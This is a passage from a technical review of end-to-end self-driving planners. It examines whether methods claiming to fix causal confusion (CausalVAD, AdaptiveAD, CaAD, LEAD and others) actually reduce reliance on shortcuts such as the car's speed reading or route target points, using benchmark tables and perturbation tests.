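or 3.6 percentage points, so the gain is about 1.5 standard errors. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Neither success rate corresponds to a whole number of routes out of 220, so the figures may be averages over several runs, which would make the estimate somewhat more precise. The gain in driving score is no more convincing if scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, as Wang and colleagues estimated.

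The baseline is uncertain too. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists VAD-tiny on Bench2Drive with a driving score of 34.28 and a success rate of 10.45 per cent. The two driving scores for nominally the same model differ by more than CausalVAD gained. According to its supplement, CausalVAD was trained only on nuScenes and drove on the other two benchmarks without further training. If so, its higher scores there show that it copes better with unfamiliar data, but are weaker evidence of what the modules would add to a planner trained for each benchmark.

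The NAVSIM gain of 6.7 points is much larger than the variation between TransFuser's training runs. But better use of the road layout could explain the whole gain, because a camera-free planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM and the researchers did not repeat the comparison of modules there.

### A separate branch for the car's own motion

AdaptiveAD, from some of the same researchers, changes the planner's architecture instead of cleaning its features. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that VAD mixes the car's speed into its overhead feature map too early, so the planner can follow the speed reading without making much use of the scene.

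AdaptiveAD has two branches. One builds the feature map from the cameras without ego status, detects objects and lanes, and produces a plan. The other includes ego status and produces a plan without explicitly detecting anything. A fusion module combines the two plans, starting from the first branch's summary of the scene.

Tang and colleagues tested the planner on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Compared with VAD, the nuScenes error fell from 0.61 to 0.47 metres, and PDMS on NAVSIM rose from 81.2 to 86.4. On Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 44.35 to 49.47 and the success rate from 16.91 to 19.23 per cent. The increase in success rate amounts to only five more routes, or 0.6 standard errors by the same calculation as for CausalVAD.

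They also added the components one at a time on nuScenes:

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| One branch, with ego status | 0.57 m | 0.22% |
| Two branches and fusion | 0.62 m | 0.15% |
| Adding distillation between the branches | 0.58 m | 0.08% |
| Adding the scene summary to fusion | 0.52 m | 0.12% |
| Adding a mapping task | 0.47 m | 0.12% |

The second row is the clearest test of the causal idea. Separating the branches made the plans less like the expert's but reduced collisions by about a third. This is consistent with the planner relying less on its own motion and more on the scene, but the test is open-loop and the two-branch version also has more layers. The later improvement in accuracy came from components that do not separate speed from the scene.

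One of those components, distillation, may even reconnect them. Without ego status, the car's movement blurs the first branch's features. Distillation corrects this by training these features to resemble the second branch's, which contain speed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that speed information could leak back this way, but they consider the risk small because the training concentrates on areas around other road users.

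### How much do they still depend on speed?

Both groups of experiments altered the speed reading while leaving the cameras alone. This table gives each planner's result with the correct speed, followed by the result with the speed set to zero:

| Planner | nuScenes error | NAVSIM PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 → 6.94 m | 80.5 → 47.1 | 42.73 → 12.09 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 → 4.80 m | 87.2 → 58.1 | 49.83 → 18.05 |
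| VAD | 0.61 → 5.54 m | 81.2 → 51.5 | 44.35 → 14.63 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 → 4.08 m | 86.4 → 61.4 | 49.47 → 19.91 |

Without speed, the error on nuScenes grew 8.9-fold in CausalVAD and 9.4-fold in its baseline, VAD-tiny. CausalVAD therefore depended on speed almost as much as VAD-tiny, relative to its normal accuracy. Halving the speed reading, or raising it by 50%, increased the error by a slightly larger factor in CausalVAD than in VAD-tiny. AdaptiveAD's error grew 8.7-fold without speed, compared with 9.1-fold for VAD.

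The ratio can understate an improvement when a planner's normal errors are small, because those errors are the denominator. The distance the plan moved is a closer measure of reliance. This distance must lie between the difference and the sum of the two errors, which gives 4.3 to 5.3 metres for CausalVAD and 6.2 to 7.7 metres for VAD-tiny. CausalVAD's plan therefore moved less than VAD-tiny's when the speed reading was zero. AdaptiveAD's plan also moved less than VAD's, by 3.6 to 4.6 metres compared with 4.9 to 6.2.

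In closed loop, this advantage mostly disappears. Setting the speed to zero lowered CausalVAD's driving score by 31.8 points, compared with 30.6 for its baseline, VAD-tiny. AdaptiveAD lost 29.6 points and its baseline, VAD, lost 29.7. With the speed set to zero, CausalVAD and AdaptiveAD still drove better than their baselines, but by about the same margin as with a correct reading.

CausalVAD and VAD-tiny differed clearly only when the researchers set the speed to 100 metres per second. The nuScenes error then rose to 11 times its normal value in CausalVAD and 25 times in VAD-tiny. A planner that is less affected by an impossible speed reading may still rely too heavily on a plausible one, which is the more common danger on the road.

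The supplement to *CausalVAD* also describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with a test that changes its speed. The description may refer only to the final planning stage, because VAD adds the car's motion earlier, in the overhead feature map.

These results are some evidence that reliance on speed fell, at least in open loop. They do not show that it fell where it was excessive, because the tests average over all scenes instead of isolating those where speed is misleading. The CausalVAD paper shows one scene in which a car cuts in and the baseline's attention stays on its own past path, while CausalVAD's moves to the other car. But attention in a single scene is weak evidence about what raised the average score.

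### Correcting the path the planner imitates

Huang and colleagues attribute what they call causal confusion more to the expert's recorded path than to the planner's inputs. People drift slightly within their lane and have different driving styles, so a planner that imitates them is trained to reproduce movements with no visible cause. This problem differs from copying the car's previous action, because random drift in the recorded path does not make that action a better predictor of the next one.

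Their method, perception-guided self-supervision, adds three training signals:

- The planner learns to choose between the current lane and the lanes to the left and right.
- Each point of the expert's path moves to the nearest point on the centre line of the chosen lane, if that line is close enough. Otherwise the original point remains.
- A penalty applies when the planned path overlaps with the predicted path of another road user.

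On Bench2Drive, the method reached a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64 per cent, compared with 42.35 and 15.00 for the larger version of VAD. That is 74 more routes, far more than chance could explain. Huang and colleagues also compared versions of their own planner on the merging and overtaking routes. The table gives success rates in per cent and the open-loop error:

| Training | Merging | Overtaking | Mean | Error |
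|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.46 | 13.33 | 14.89 | 0.87 m |
| Adding centre-line targets | 24.44 | 26.25 | 25.35 | 0.78 m |
| Adding lane choice | 23.75 | 44.44 | 34.10 | 0.75 m |
| Adding the collision penalty | 35.00 | 73.33 | 54.17 | 0.77 m |
| Imitation and collision penalty only | 25.00 | 6.67 | 15.84 | 0.90 m |
| The three new signals, no imitation | 31.25 | 35.56 | 33.40 | 2.89 m |

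This is the strongest evidence in the group that a change in training improved closed-loop driving while the architecture stayed much the same. Open-loop error alone would not have revealed the improvement. The collision penalty raised the mean success rate by 20 points while slightly increasing the error, and the version without imitation drove more than twice as well as plain imitation even though its error was over three times as large.

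The gains may come from extra supervision about good driving rather than from less reliance on a shortcut. The collision penalty directly trains the planner to keep away from other vehicles, and the lane choice indicates when to change lanes. Used without the lane signals, the penalty made overtaking worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution around stationary obstacles.

Extra labels may also account for some of the gain. The full method trains the perception network to find lane centre lines, using the simulator's map, and to recognise traffic lights. The imitation-only version appears to have used VAD's ordinary perception training. The experiments do not include a planner trained with the same new labels but with the expert's original path as its target. That comparison would show how much the labels contribute.

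The centre-line targets would also do little about inertia if they follow the published formula. If the expert is 14 metres ahead after two seconds and 0.3 metres to the left of the centre line, the corrected target is still about 14 metres ahead, so the planner continues to imitate the expert's braking and acceleration. However, the large error without imitation suggests that the targets may lose more of the expert's timing in practice. Huang and colleagues did not alter the speed reading or any other input, so their results support the claim of better closed-loop driving but do not show how much the planner relies on any of its inputs.

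### "Causal" in the sense of other drivers' reactions

CaAD has an even higher Bench2Drive score of 87.53, with a success rate of 71.81 per cent. It cannot be ranked against the other methods on those figures because it started from a much stronger planner, HiP-AD. Planners can also differ in the expert data they learned from. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many earlier planners learned from the expert program Think2Drive, while some newer ones learned from a stronger one, PDM-Lite.

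*Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" to mean the way cars influence one another. For example, a merge may be safe only if the car behind yields. A planner that predicts its own path and the other car's path separately can plan to merge while predicting that the car behind won't slow down.

CaAD therefore learns to predict several versions of the next few seconds, each with a path for the car and matching paths for the vehicles that might get in its way. During training, it selects the version whose path for the car is closest to the expert's, then corrects the other vehicles' paths in that version. It keeps separate predictions for vehicles that are unlikely to interact with the car.

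A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The planner samples several paths, and a formula similar to PDMS scores them for safety, progress and comfort. Training makes paths that score above the group's average more likely and paths that collide less likely. The scoring uses the predicted movements of other vehicles, so the planner gets feedback on a plan's consequences without driving in the simulator.

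Moon and colleagues separated the two stages on a subset of 54 Bench2Drive routes, with shorter training:

| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 83.12 | 62.96% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 87.43 | 64.81% | 35 |
| Joint prediction only | 88.61 | 75.93% | 41 |
| Both | 91.05 | 79.63% | 43 |

Joint prediction accounts for seven of the nine additional routes, so most of the gain did not come from reinforcement learning feedback. The planner completed only 35 routes when the researchers chose among the versions without giving priority to the car's own path. But a difference of seven routes out of 54 is about 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence for joint prediction is no stronger than the evidence for CausalVAD.

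With full training and all 220 routes, the gain was smaller. When Moon and colleagues ran HiP-AD themselves, it had a driving score of 86.38 and a success rate of 66.82 per cent. CaAD scored 1.15 points higher and completed 11 more routes. HiP-AD's published results are better, at 86.77 and 69.09 per cent, and CaAD beats that success rate by only six routes. A variant that applied reinforcement learning to every vehicle completed three fewer routes than the reproduced HiP-AD.

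The results by driving skill fit the researchers' explanation better than they fit the removal of a shortcut. In merging, where other drivers' reactions matter most, CaAD succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the published HiP-AD. In emergency braking, both succeeded 83.33 per cent of the time, though CaAD should have done better if it had stopped the planner from following its own motion. CaAD also drove more slowly and smoothly, and it still failed to make way for emergency vehicles.

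On NAVSIM, CaAD scored 91.1, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, whose set-up it followed on this benchmark. Moon and colleagues trained this version of CaAD with a reward based on PDMS, the measure used to test it, and did not report separate NAVSIM results for joint prediction. The higher score could therefore come largely from training on the test measure.

### Planning for an empty road first

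In *CausalDrive*, a newer planner, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the path the car would take if no other road users were present. They write this as an intervention, do(A = ∅), where A stands for the surrounding road users. They construct the path from the map, the navigation command, the speed limit and the car's current speed, rather than observing it. One part of the network learns to predict this empty-road path, and another learns how the expert's path differs from it. The differences should come mainly from following, yielding and overtaking.

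The additions to DiffusionDrive had these effects on NAVSIM:

| Version | Time-to-collision subscore | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| Empty-road path only | 70.7 | 78.7 |
| Adding the correction for traffic | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| Adding a ranking module | 95.9 | 91.2 |

The causal split therefore accounts for at most 1.8 of the 3.1 points gained. The rest came from the ranking module, which learns to predict the benchmark's scores and picks the path with the highest predicted score. The 1.8 points also include the benefit of a new training target derived from the map. ResAD, a planner that predicts corrections to the path the car would follow if its motion didn't change, scored 88.8 with the same type of image encoder, so some of the gain may come from predicting corrections instead of whole paths.

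Wei and colleagues also examined scenes in which the expert departed furthest from the empty-road path. In these scenes, CausalDrive scored 82.3 on EPDMS, compared with 73.7 for DiffusionDrive. This advantage may have more to do with following the road than with reacting to other drivers. CausalDrive's score for staying on the road was 6 points higher (92.7 against 86.7), but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was only 1.2 points higher (97.5 against 96.3). The researchers did not test CausalDrive in closed loop or change its speed reading, which also helps determine the empty-road path.

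## What else has raised closed-loop driving scores?

Most of the largest gains in closed-loop driving have come from changing the expert that planners imitate, the route information they receive, or how they train in simulation. New demonstrations, new route inputs, more data and more sensors together raised one planner's Bench2Drive score from 83.6 to 95.2. Training in simulation raised a small network's nuPlan score to 87, from 32 after behaviour cloning. Some of these changes may also weaken a shortcut, which could explain part of the gain. Weakening a shortcut can also do harm, because at least one shortcut helps a drifting car return to its route.

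### Steering towards the next route point

Many CARLA planners receive their route as a series of target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why planners trained only on recordings recovered so well from steering errors. When they forced cars out of their lane, the planned paths headed for the nearest target point. The expert's path in the recordings always went through these points, so steering straight at them fits the training data. This returns the car to its lane if the point is close, but if the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and can end up in the oncoming lane.

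Jaeger and colleagues trained some versions of TransFuser with target points and others with plain commands such as "turn right". To teach recovery, they added training images for some versions from a randomly shifted and rotated camera, with the target path corrected to match.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 |
| Commands, shifted camera | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 |
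| Target points | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 |
| Target points, new decoder | 43 ± 6 | 93 ± 3 |
| Target points, new decoder, shifted camera | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 |

Replacing the target points with commands removed the shortcut, but the car then completed 28 percentage points less of its route. It strayed from the route 0.86 times per kilometre, whereas it never strayed with target points. Like the speed reading, target points provide useful information as well as a shortcut. They carry accurate map information that commands lack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shortcut.

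The more successful fix kept the points but changed how the network combined them with the camera and laser data. TransFuser averaged its features over all locations before planning. In one scene, its path veered into the oncoming lane even though its map of the road was quite accurate, so the information was lost between perception and planning. A decoder that preserved location information roughly halved collisions with fixed objects, from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and the shifted camera reduced them to 0.10.

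How the planner set its speed was unrelated to this shortcut but mattered about as much. The planner assigned probabilities to four target speeds. Driving at the most likely speed gave a driving score of 40, while driving at the average of the four, weighted by probability, gave 50.

### What the expert sees and the student cannot

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) looked for faults in the expert. The student, TransFuser version 5, had learned from the expert program PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, including those the student's sensors cannot detect.

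This could create a shortcut. Suppose the expert passes a parked van 100 times, and in 10 cases it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind the van. At the moment it starts to brake, all 100 camera images look alike, so the student can learn only that the expert brakes 10 per cent of the time. A moment later, the car has slowed in exactly those 10 recordings, and the speed reading predicts the braking perfectly. Cloning therefore favours a policy that brakes when the car is already slowing, but when the student drives, nothing makes its car start to slow.

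The hidden pedestrian is an unobserved common cause of the earlier slowing and the later braking, a kind of confounding that Spencer and colleagues accept as a real problem. Hiding the speed reading from the student would not make the first moment of braking more predictable. An expert that ignores hidden pedestrians does not produce the misleading correlation, so this part of LEAD is, at least in principle, a remedy for confounding.

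The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards without relying on exact forecasts, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the same student on the same amount of data from the new expert, then changed how it received its route. The table gives driving scores, with each row adding to the one above:

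| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| LEAD's driving | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point supplied earlier | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |
| More data and sensors, larger image encoder | 62 ± 1 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |

The new demonstrations added 11.5 points on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long, but only 1.4 on Bench2Drive, whose routes average about 150 metres. The new expert had almost the same driving scores as PDM-Lite on both benchmarks, so a higher-scoring expert does not explain the student's improvement.

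However, the student may have improved because the expert was more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues changed what the expert could see and how carefully it drove at the same time, and they did not test whether the student relied less on its speed reading. Training a student on an equally cautious expert that still reacted to hidden pedestrians would separate the effects of the two changes.

### Weakening the pull of the target point

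The next two steps in the table address the shortcut that Jaeger and colleagues found. In version 5, a small recurrent network at the end of the planner combined the finished plan with the target point. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the point's strong influence partly to this late position, which left the planner little opportunity to weigh the point against the scene. They removed the small network, a change made earlier in the planner PlanT 2.0, and supplied the point alongside the scene features. They also added the previous and following target points, because a single point does not show whether the car needs to change lanes on the way.

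The resulting planner, TransFuser v6, had fewer infractions overall but left its route more often, because it no longer steered so sharply back towards the points. One would expect this side effect if the shortcut had weakened. The side effect and the higher scores on a nearly unchanged architecture are better evidence than we have for most of the explicitly causal planners. Nguyen and colleagues report that the planner became less sensitive to the exact position of the point, but give no measurements of this.

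The three controlled steps account for about half of the total gain on each benchmark. The rest came with extra sensors, a larger image encoder and 73 hours of driving instead of 40. The final score of 95 is therefore weak evidence of how much any single shortcut had lowered the score.

In these experiments, the standard deviation between training seeds was 0.3 to 0.7 points, far below the 5 points that Wang and colleagues estimated for repeated runs of a model. With a planner this consistent, three seeds are enough to detect a gain of about 2 points on Bench2Drive.

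The new planner still performed poorly in Town13, where routes average 12 kilometres and which was not in the training data. The driving score rose from 1.08 to 3.52, and a distance-adjusted version rose from 2.12 to 4.04, compared with 58.50 for PDM-Lite. The new planner completed 39.7 per cent of its routes on average, compared with 50.2 per cent for version 5.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted the planner to recorded traffic. Adding CARLA data to its training raised PDMS on NAVSIM v1 from 85.4 to 86.4, EPDMS on NAVSIM v2 from 28.3 to 31.4, and the rater score on Waymo's set from 7.51 to 7.76. They used only CARLA's perception labels, not the expert's driving, so these gains cannot come from imitating a better-matched expert.

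### When is practice enough?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and expert to behavior cloning itself, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning. Spencer and colleagues had already worked out that the benefit to expect from such training depends on whether the model can reproduce the expert's decisions exactly and whether the expert ever visited the situations the model gets into.

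| Regime | Can the model match the expert? | Did the expert visit the model's situations? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not decisive | More recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | New expert labels, as in DAgger |

In the middle regime, there is a limit C on how many times more often the model meets any situation than the expert did. If the model errs with probability ε on the expert's data, cloning adds at most TCε mistakes over T steps, or T²ε if that is smaller. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, that is 0.5 mistakes, compared with 10 in the worst case. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, brings the bound down to about Tε, or 0.1, without asking the expert anything new. One version of it runs the model in a simulator and gives each recorded example the weight

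ρ_model(s) / ρ_expert(s),

the frequency of situation s in the model's driving divided by its frequency in the expert's.

In the hypothetical traffic-light recording, the expert is in the state "brake was on, light is now green" for one of 99 frames. The copying policy is in that state for 40 frames because it never pulls away. ALICE would therefore give frame 61 a weight of 40, so the copying policy's mistake there would count as 40 errors instead of one. Keyframe weighting uses the same idea with a fixed weight of 5 but needs no simulator.

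Reweighting fails in situations the expert never visited, because there are no examples to reweight. For instance, if the policy's input also includes how long the light has been green, the training data has no example of standing still ten seconds into the green phase. An expert has to label that situation to supply one.

When the model lacks necessary information, practice does not replace changing its inputs or representation. If TransFuser's decoder loses the position of the road, reweighting the same examples may not restore it. With the hidden pedestrian, even fresh labels would show the expert braking for no visible reason. They would still weaken the link between slowing and braking, because the student's car would not have slowed beforehand.

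Spencer and colleagues could not show ALICE's advantage on the standard control tasks, where behavior cloning already did well. Fresh labels have not always produced large gains either. DAgger, for example, produced only a modest gain on NoCrash.

### The same network with and without practice

Canevaro and colleagues provide a more direct test on nuPlan. They trained one small network by cloning and by three methods that let it drive among replayed traffic. Their own method gives the car a reward at each step:

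r = 0.7 · exp(−d / 3m) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v*| / 4).

Here d is the car's distance from the human driver's position at that time, m is how far the human has moved since the last step, and v and v* are the speeds of the car and the human in metres per second. If the car is still waiting at a green light when the human has reached 8 m/s, the speed term falls from 1 to 0.14. The term stays low while the car stands still, whereas cloning counts the failure to pull away as one wrong frame.

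| Training | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | Hard split, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 | 19.50 |
| Learned reward (AIRL) | 51.74 | 58.74 | 52.09 |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 77.19 | 78.05 | 65.35 |
| Reward for staying near the human path | 90.38 | 86.51 | 74.50 |

In traffic that reacts to the car, practice added 53 to 55 points over cloning, and the gain was about the same at seven network sizes from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters.

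The cloned network is a weak baseline, though. It received the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, which often make cloned planners worse, and it had none of the usual training aids. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their method to the encoders of established planners, scores improved much less over the original planners: by 1.3 points for PlanTF, 5.3 for PLUTO and 3.3 for Diffusion Planner. They also had to change the planners' inputs and outputs, so even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of practice.

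Practice could have helped by weakening shortcuts or by teaching the car to correct small errors. When the researchers added strong random noise to the controls, their planner still scored above 82 in traffic that reacts to the car, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40. This supports the error-correction explanation, because noise pushes a car off course whether or not its planner relies on a shortcut. The researchers also found that the car's own readings helped only after practice, which fits the shortcut explanation.

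### Rewards aimed at causal confusion

Some developers of reinforcement-learning methods say they want to solve causal confusion. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of dense traffic into photorealistic scenes in which a camera-driven planner could practise, and trained it by alternating reinforcement learning with imitation. In tests on 337 new scenes, the planner collided in 22.9 per cent when trained by imitation alone, and in 8.9 per cent when trained with four steps of reinforcement learning for every step of imitation.

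The experiments with different rewards suggest why. When the researchers removed only the penalty for hitting moving road users, the collision rate was 23.8 per cent, no better than with imitation alone. Practice therefore reduced collisions only when the training penalised them directly. RAD also has a training signal that makes braking more likely after a collision with something ahead. The planner may have learned to avoid collisions without relying any less on its own motion, but the researchers did not test this. Huang and colleagues had obtained a large gain from a collision penalty without any practice in simulation.

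*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering images. Its planner receives a recorded camera view and chooses a path and a target speed. A simplified simulation then moves the car, while a second network predicts how other road users would react. The planner learns to choose the path by imitation and the speed by reinforcement learning. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 10.29 per cent higher than that of Raw2Drive, an earlier reinforcement-learning planner. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to less reliance on shortcuts.

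PerlAD's simulated training also shares a limitation with the second stage of NAVSIM v2. Each simulation starts from a recorded view and the expert's recorded motion, so the planner never has to deal with the consequences of having stopped the car itself.

The changed goals in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* provide a better test of copying. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation gained 19 percentage points with the changed goals and 7 with the original ones. A remedy for copying should help more when the goals change, but the larger gain could equally be because the combined planner took the goal as an input and the imitation model did not. The share of runs that did not reach the goal but also did not crash or leave the road fell from 45 to 1 per cent, though many of these runs ended in crashes or off the road instead. Reinforcement learning alone reached only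 4 per cent of the new goals.

### Hand-written planners as a check

A hand-written planner can pick up a shortcut from recordings of human driving only through the few settings its designer tunes on them. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, used such planners to find out how much of a model's poor driving comes from its learned planner. He started from UniAD, a camera-driven model that detects road users, predicts their movements and plans a path. He kept its perception fixed and replaced only its planner, trying 16 textbook methods with settings tuned on other data.

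On HUGSIM, nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best one searches for a path the car can physically follow, then optimises the movement along it. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, with a standard error of 1.4 points on the gain. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be the cause.

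The gain was 18.8 points in scenarios with a stationary car. UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 of 80 cases, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. Detecting an obstacle and driving into it anyway resembles the failure that Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5. The collisions do not resemble inertia, because every run starts at 1 m/s and UniAD's planner accelerates faster than the textbook one. Caution alone does not explain the gain, which was 14.6 points even in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

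The difference of almost 10 points is only a rough guide to how much shortcuts lower driving scores. In scenarios with no added cars, which had less traffic to ignore, the textbook planner still gained 8.1 points, so part of its advantage comes from other aspects of planning. But a learned planner without shortcuts might do better than a hand-written one. Look tested only one learned planner on shared perception, and HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

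On nuPlan's hard split with reacting traffic, where planners receive exact positions, Look's best planner scored 79.3. PlanTF scored 66.1 with the attention constraint, the better of the two remedies tested on it, and Canevaro and colleagues' small network scored 74.5 after practice. Practice thus closed more than half of the gap between the attention constraint and Look's planner, although the three planners differ in design and nuPlan's rule-driven traffic may favour hand-written planners like Look's.

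## How can reliance on a shortcut be measured directly?

Researchers can measure reliance directly by changing one thing in a scene, keeping the rest fixed, and comparing the model's plans before and after. Deciding whether the plan should have changed is hard, because a good driver also reacts to much of the scene. Researchers have based that decision on human labels, the design of simulated scenes, and a formula from physics. Their tests suggest that recent models respond more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones, but sometimes act on cues that no driver should trust.

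Changes of this kind include freezing past camera frames and falsifying the speed reading, as in the tests of copying and of CausalVAD. The tests in this section mostly change the objects around the car.

### Deleting road users that don't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five labellers watch each 20-second recording from a Waymo data set and mark every road user they thought influenced the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if even one labeller marked it, because deleting a real cause by mistake would spoil the test. On average, only 13 per cent of road users met this standard.

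The researchers then deleted all the others and ran forecasting models, which predict where the Waymo car will go. Each model proposes six paths, and its error E is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest proposal. They measured sensitivity over n scenes as

(1/n) Σᵢ |Eᵢ(after deletion) − Eᵢ(before deletion)|.

The absolute value is needed because deletion often improves a prediction, as it did in 43 per cent of scenes for the model MultiPath++. That model's average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but its error in each scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres. Across all the models, this average change was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error.

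Deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres on average, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones (0.145 metres). But there were far more irrelevant ones to delete. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, removing the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres.

### Is an emptied street a fair test?

Deleting most of the traffic from a scene may make it unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail for that reason. Roelofs and colleagues raise this possibility, and sensitivity did grow with the number of road users deleted. They also found predictions that broke the rules of the road map after a deletion, which suggests that the models had partly inferred the road layout from other vehicles.

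Training on scenes with missing road users reduced sensitivity slightly. Randomly dropping stationary road users lowered it from 25.1 to 22.3 per cent of the original error in one model, and dropping those labelled irrelevant lowered it from 38.0 to 37.0 per cent in another. The models may have relied less on irrelevant traffic, or deletions may have affected them less only because they had been trained on incomplete scenes. A deletion test of state dropout or PLUTO would be ambiguous for the same reason, since both train planners on incomplete inputs.

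Deleting many road users at once can also change the right answer. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) simulated crowds of pedestrians, then reran scenes with people removed to see how the others' paths changed. Removing one irrelevant neighbour made almost no difference to a pedestrian's path, but removing more than two together often changed it.

Rahimi and colleagues then compared the true effect of each neighbour with the effect that six forecasting models predicted. The models misjudged the effect of irrelevant neighbours by only 0.02 to 0.05 metres and that of relevant ones by 0.33 to 0.72 metres. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is that they respond too little to real causes, especially indirect ones. However, the comparison makes the models look better than they are, because the true effect of irrelevant neighbours is close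 to zero, so a model that ignored everyone would also make almost no error on them.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) applied the Waymo labels to two newer forecasters, MTR and EDA. They also tested a remedy, an information bottleneck on what the model learns about other road users. The table gives the change in error as a percentage of the original.

| Model | Relevant road users deleted | Irrelevant road users deleted | Ratio |
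|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

Both models distinguish relevant from irrelevant traffic better than the 2022 models did. The bottleneck reduced sensitivity to irrelevant road users, but this doesn't show that the shortcut weakened, because sensitivity to relevant ones fell by nearly the same proportion. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck didn't help the models tell the two apart.

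They also trained five copies of another forecaster with different random seeds. The road users that helped the prediction differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. Measuring one trained model may therefore give little information about another with the same design.

### Moving the roadworks

In a simulator, researchers can change a scene in ways that have an obvious correct response. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduces a planner built for this purpose. It receives a list of the exact positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects instead of camera images, so researchers can move or delete an object by editing the list. The planner learned from the expert program PDM-Lite and scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, so its failures are not due to generally poor driving.

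| Change | What the planner did | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved roadworks out of the car's way | Swerved as if they still blocked its lane | More varied obstacles |
| Removed the cones but left the warning sign | Did not react to the sign | More varied obstacles |
| Turned the waiting car by 10 to 15 degrees | Planned to drive off despite oncoming traffic | More varied situations, or larger shifts and rotations in training |
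| Moved the car closer to an obstacle | Planned a path that hit it | More variation in the expert's paths |
| Moved the car to within 6 metres of a parked vehicle about to pull out | Planned to drive on at 36 km/h | More varied timing, or real-world data |
| Raised the speed limit near a crossing pedestrian | Planned to stop closer to the pedestrian | Less dependence on vehicle dynamics |

The case in the third row closely resembles the brake lamp on the dashboard. PDM-Lite turns out of its lane only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the recordings that lane is always clear when the car has turned. The planner learned to treat the turn, which is an effect of the expert's decision, as a reason to go. Its planned speed jumped in all four scenarios the researchers tested.

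The last row suggests that a model can still rely on a shortcut after an input is removed. Gerstenecker and colleagues had left out the car's speed because early versions drove worse with it, which they attribute to causal confusion. The planner then seems to have used the speed limit to estimate the car's speed and stopping distance. If the car is already moving slowly, that estimate could make it brake too little or even accelerate.

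Unfamiliar inputs may also explain part of these results, since the expert rarely sits at an angle behind roadworks while traffic approaches. But a planner that starts to turn too early puts itself in that position, so the failure matters whatever its cause. The objection is stronger against the mass deletions in the Waymo test, because a car's own actions can't make most of the traffic on a street disappear.

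The researchers also recommend that the expert leave more room around obstacles, because it passes so close that a small planner error causes a scrape. They did not train a planner on the improved data, and some of their findings come from a single scene. They expect most of the findings to apply to camera-driven planners in CARLA because the causes lie in the recordings and the expert. LEAD later made gains with a different expert, which makes the advice plausible.

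### Could this object affect the car?

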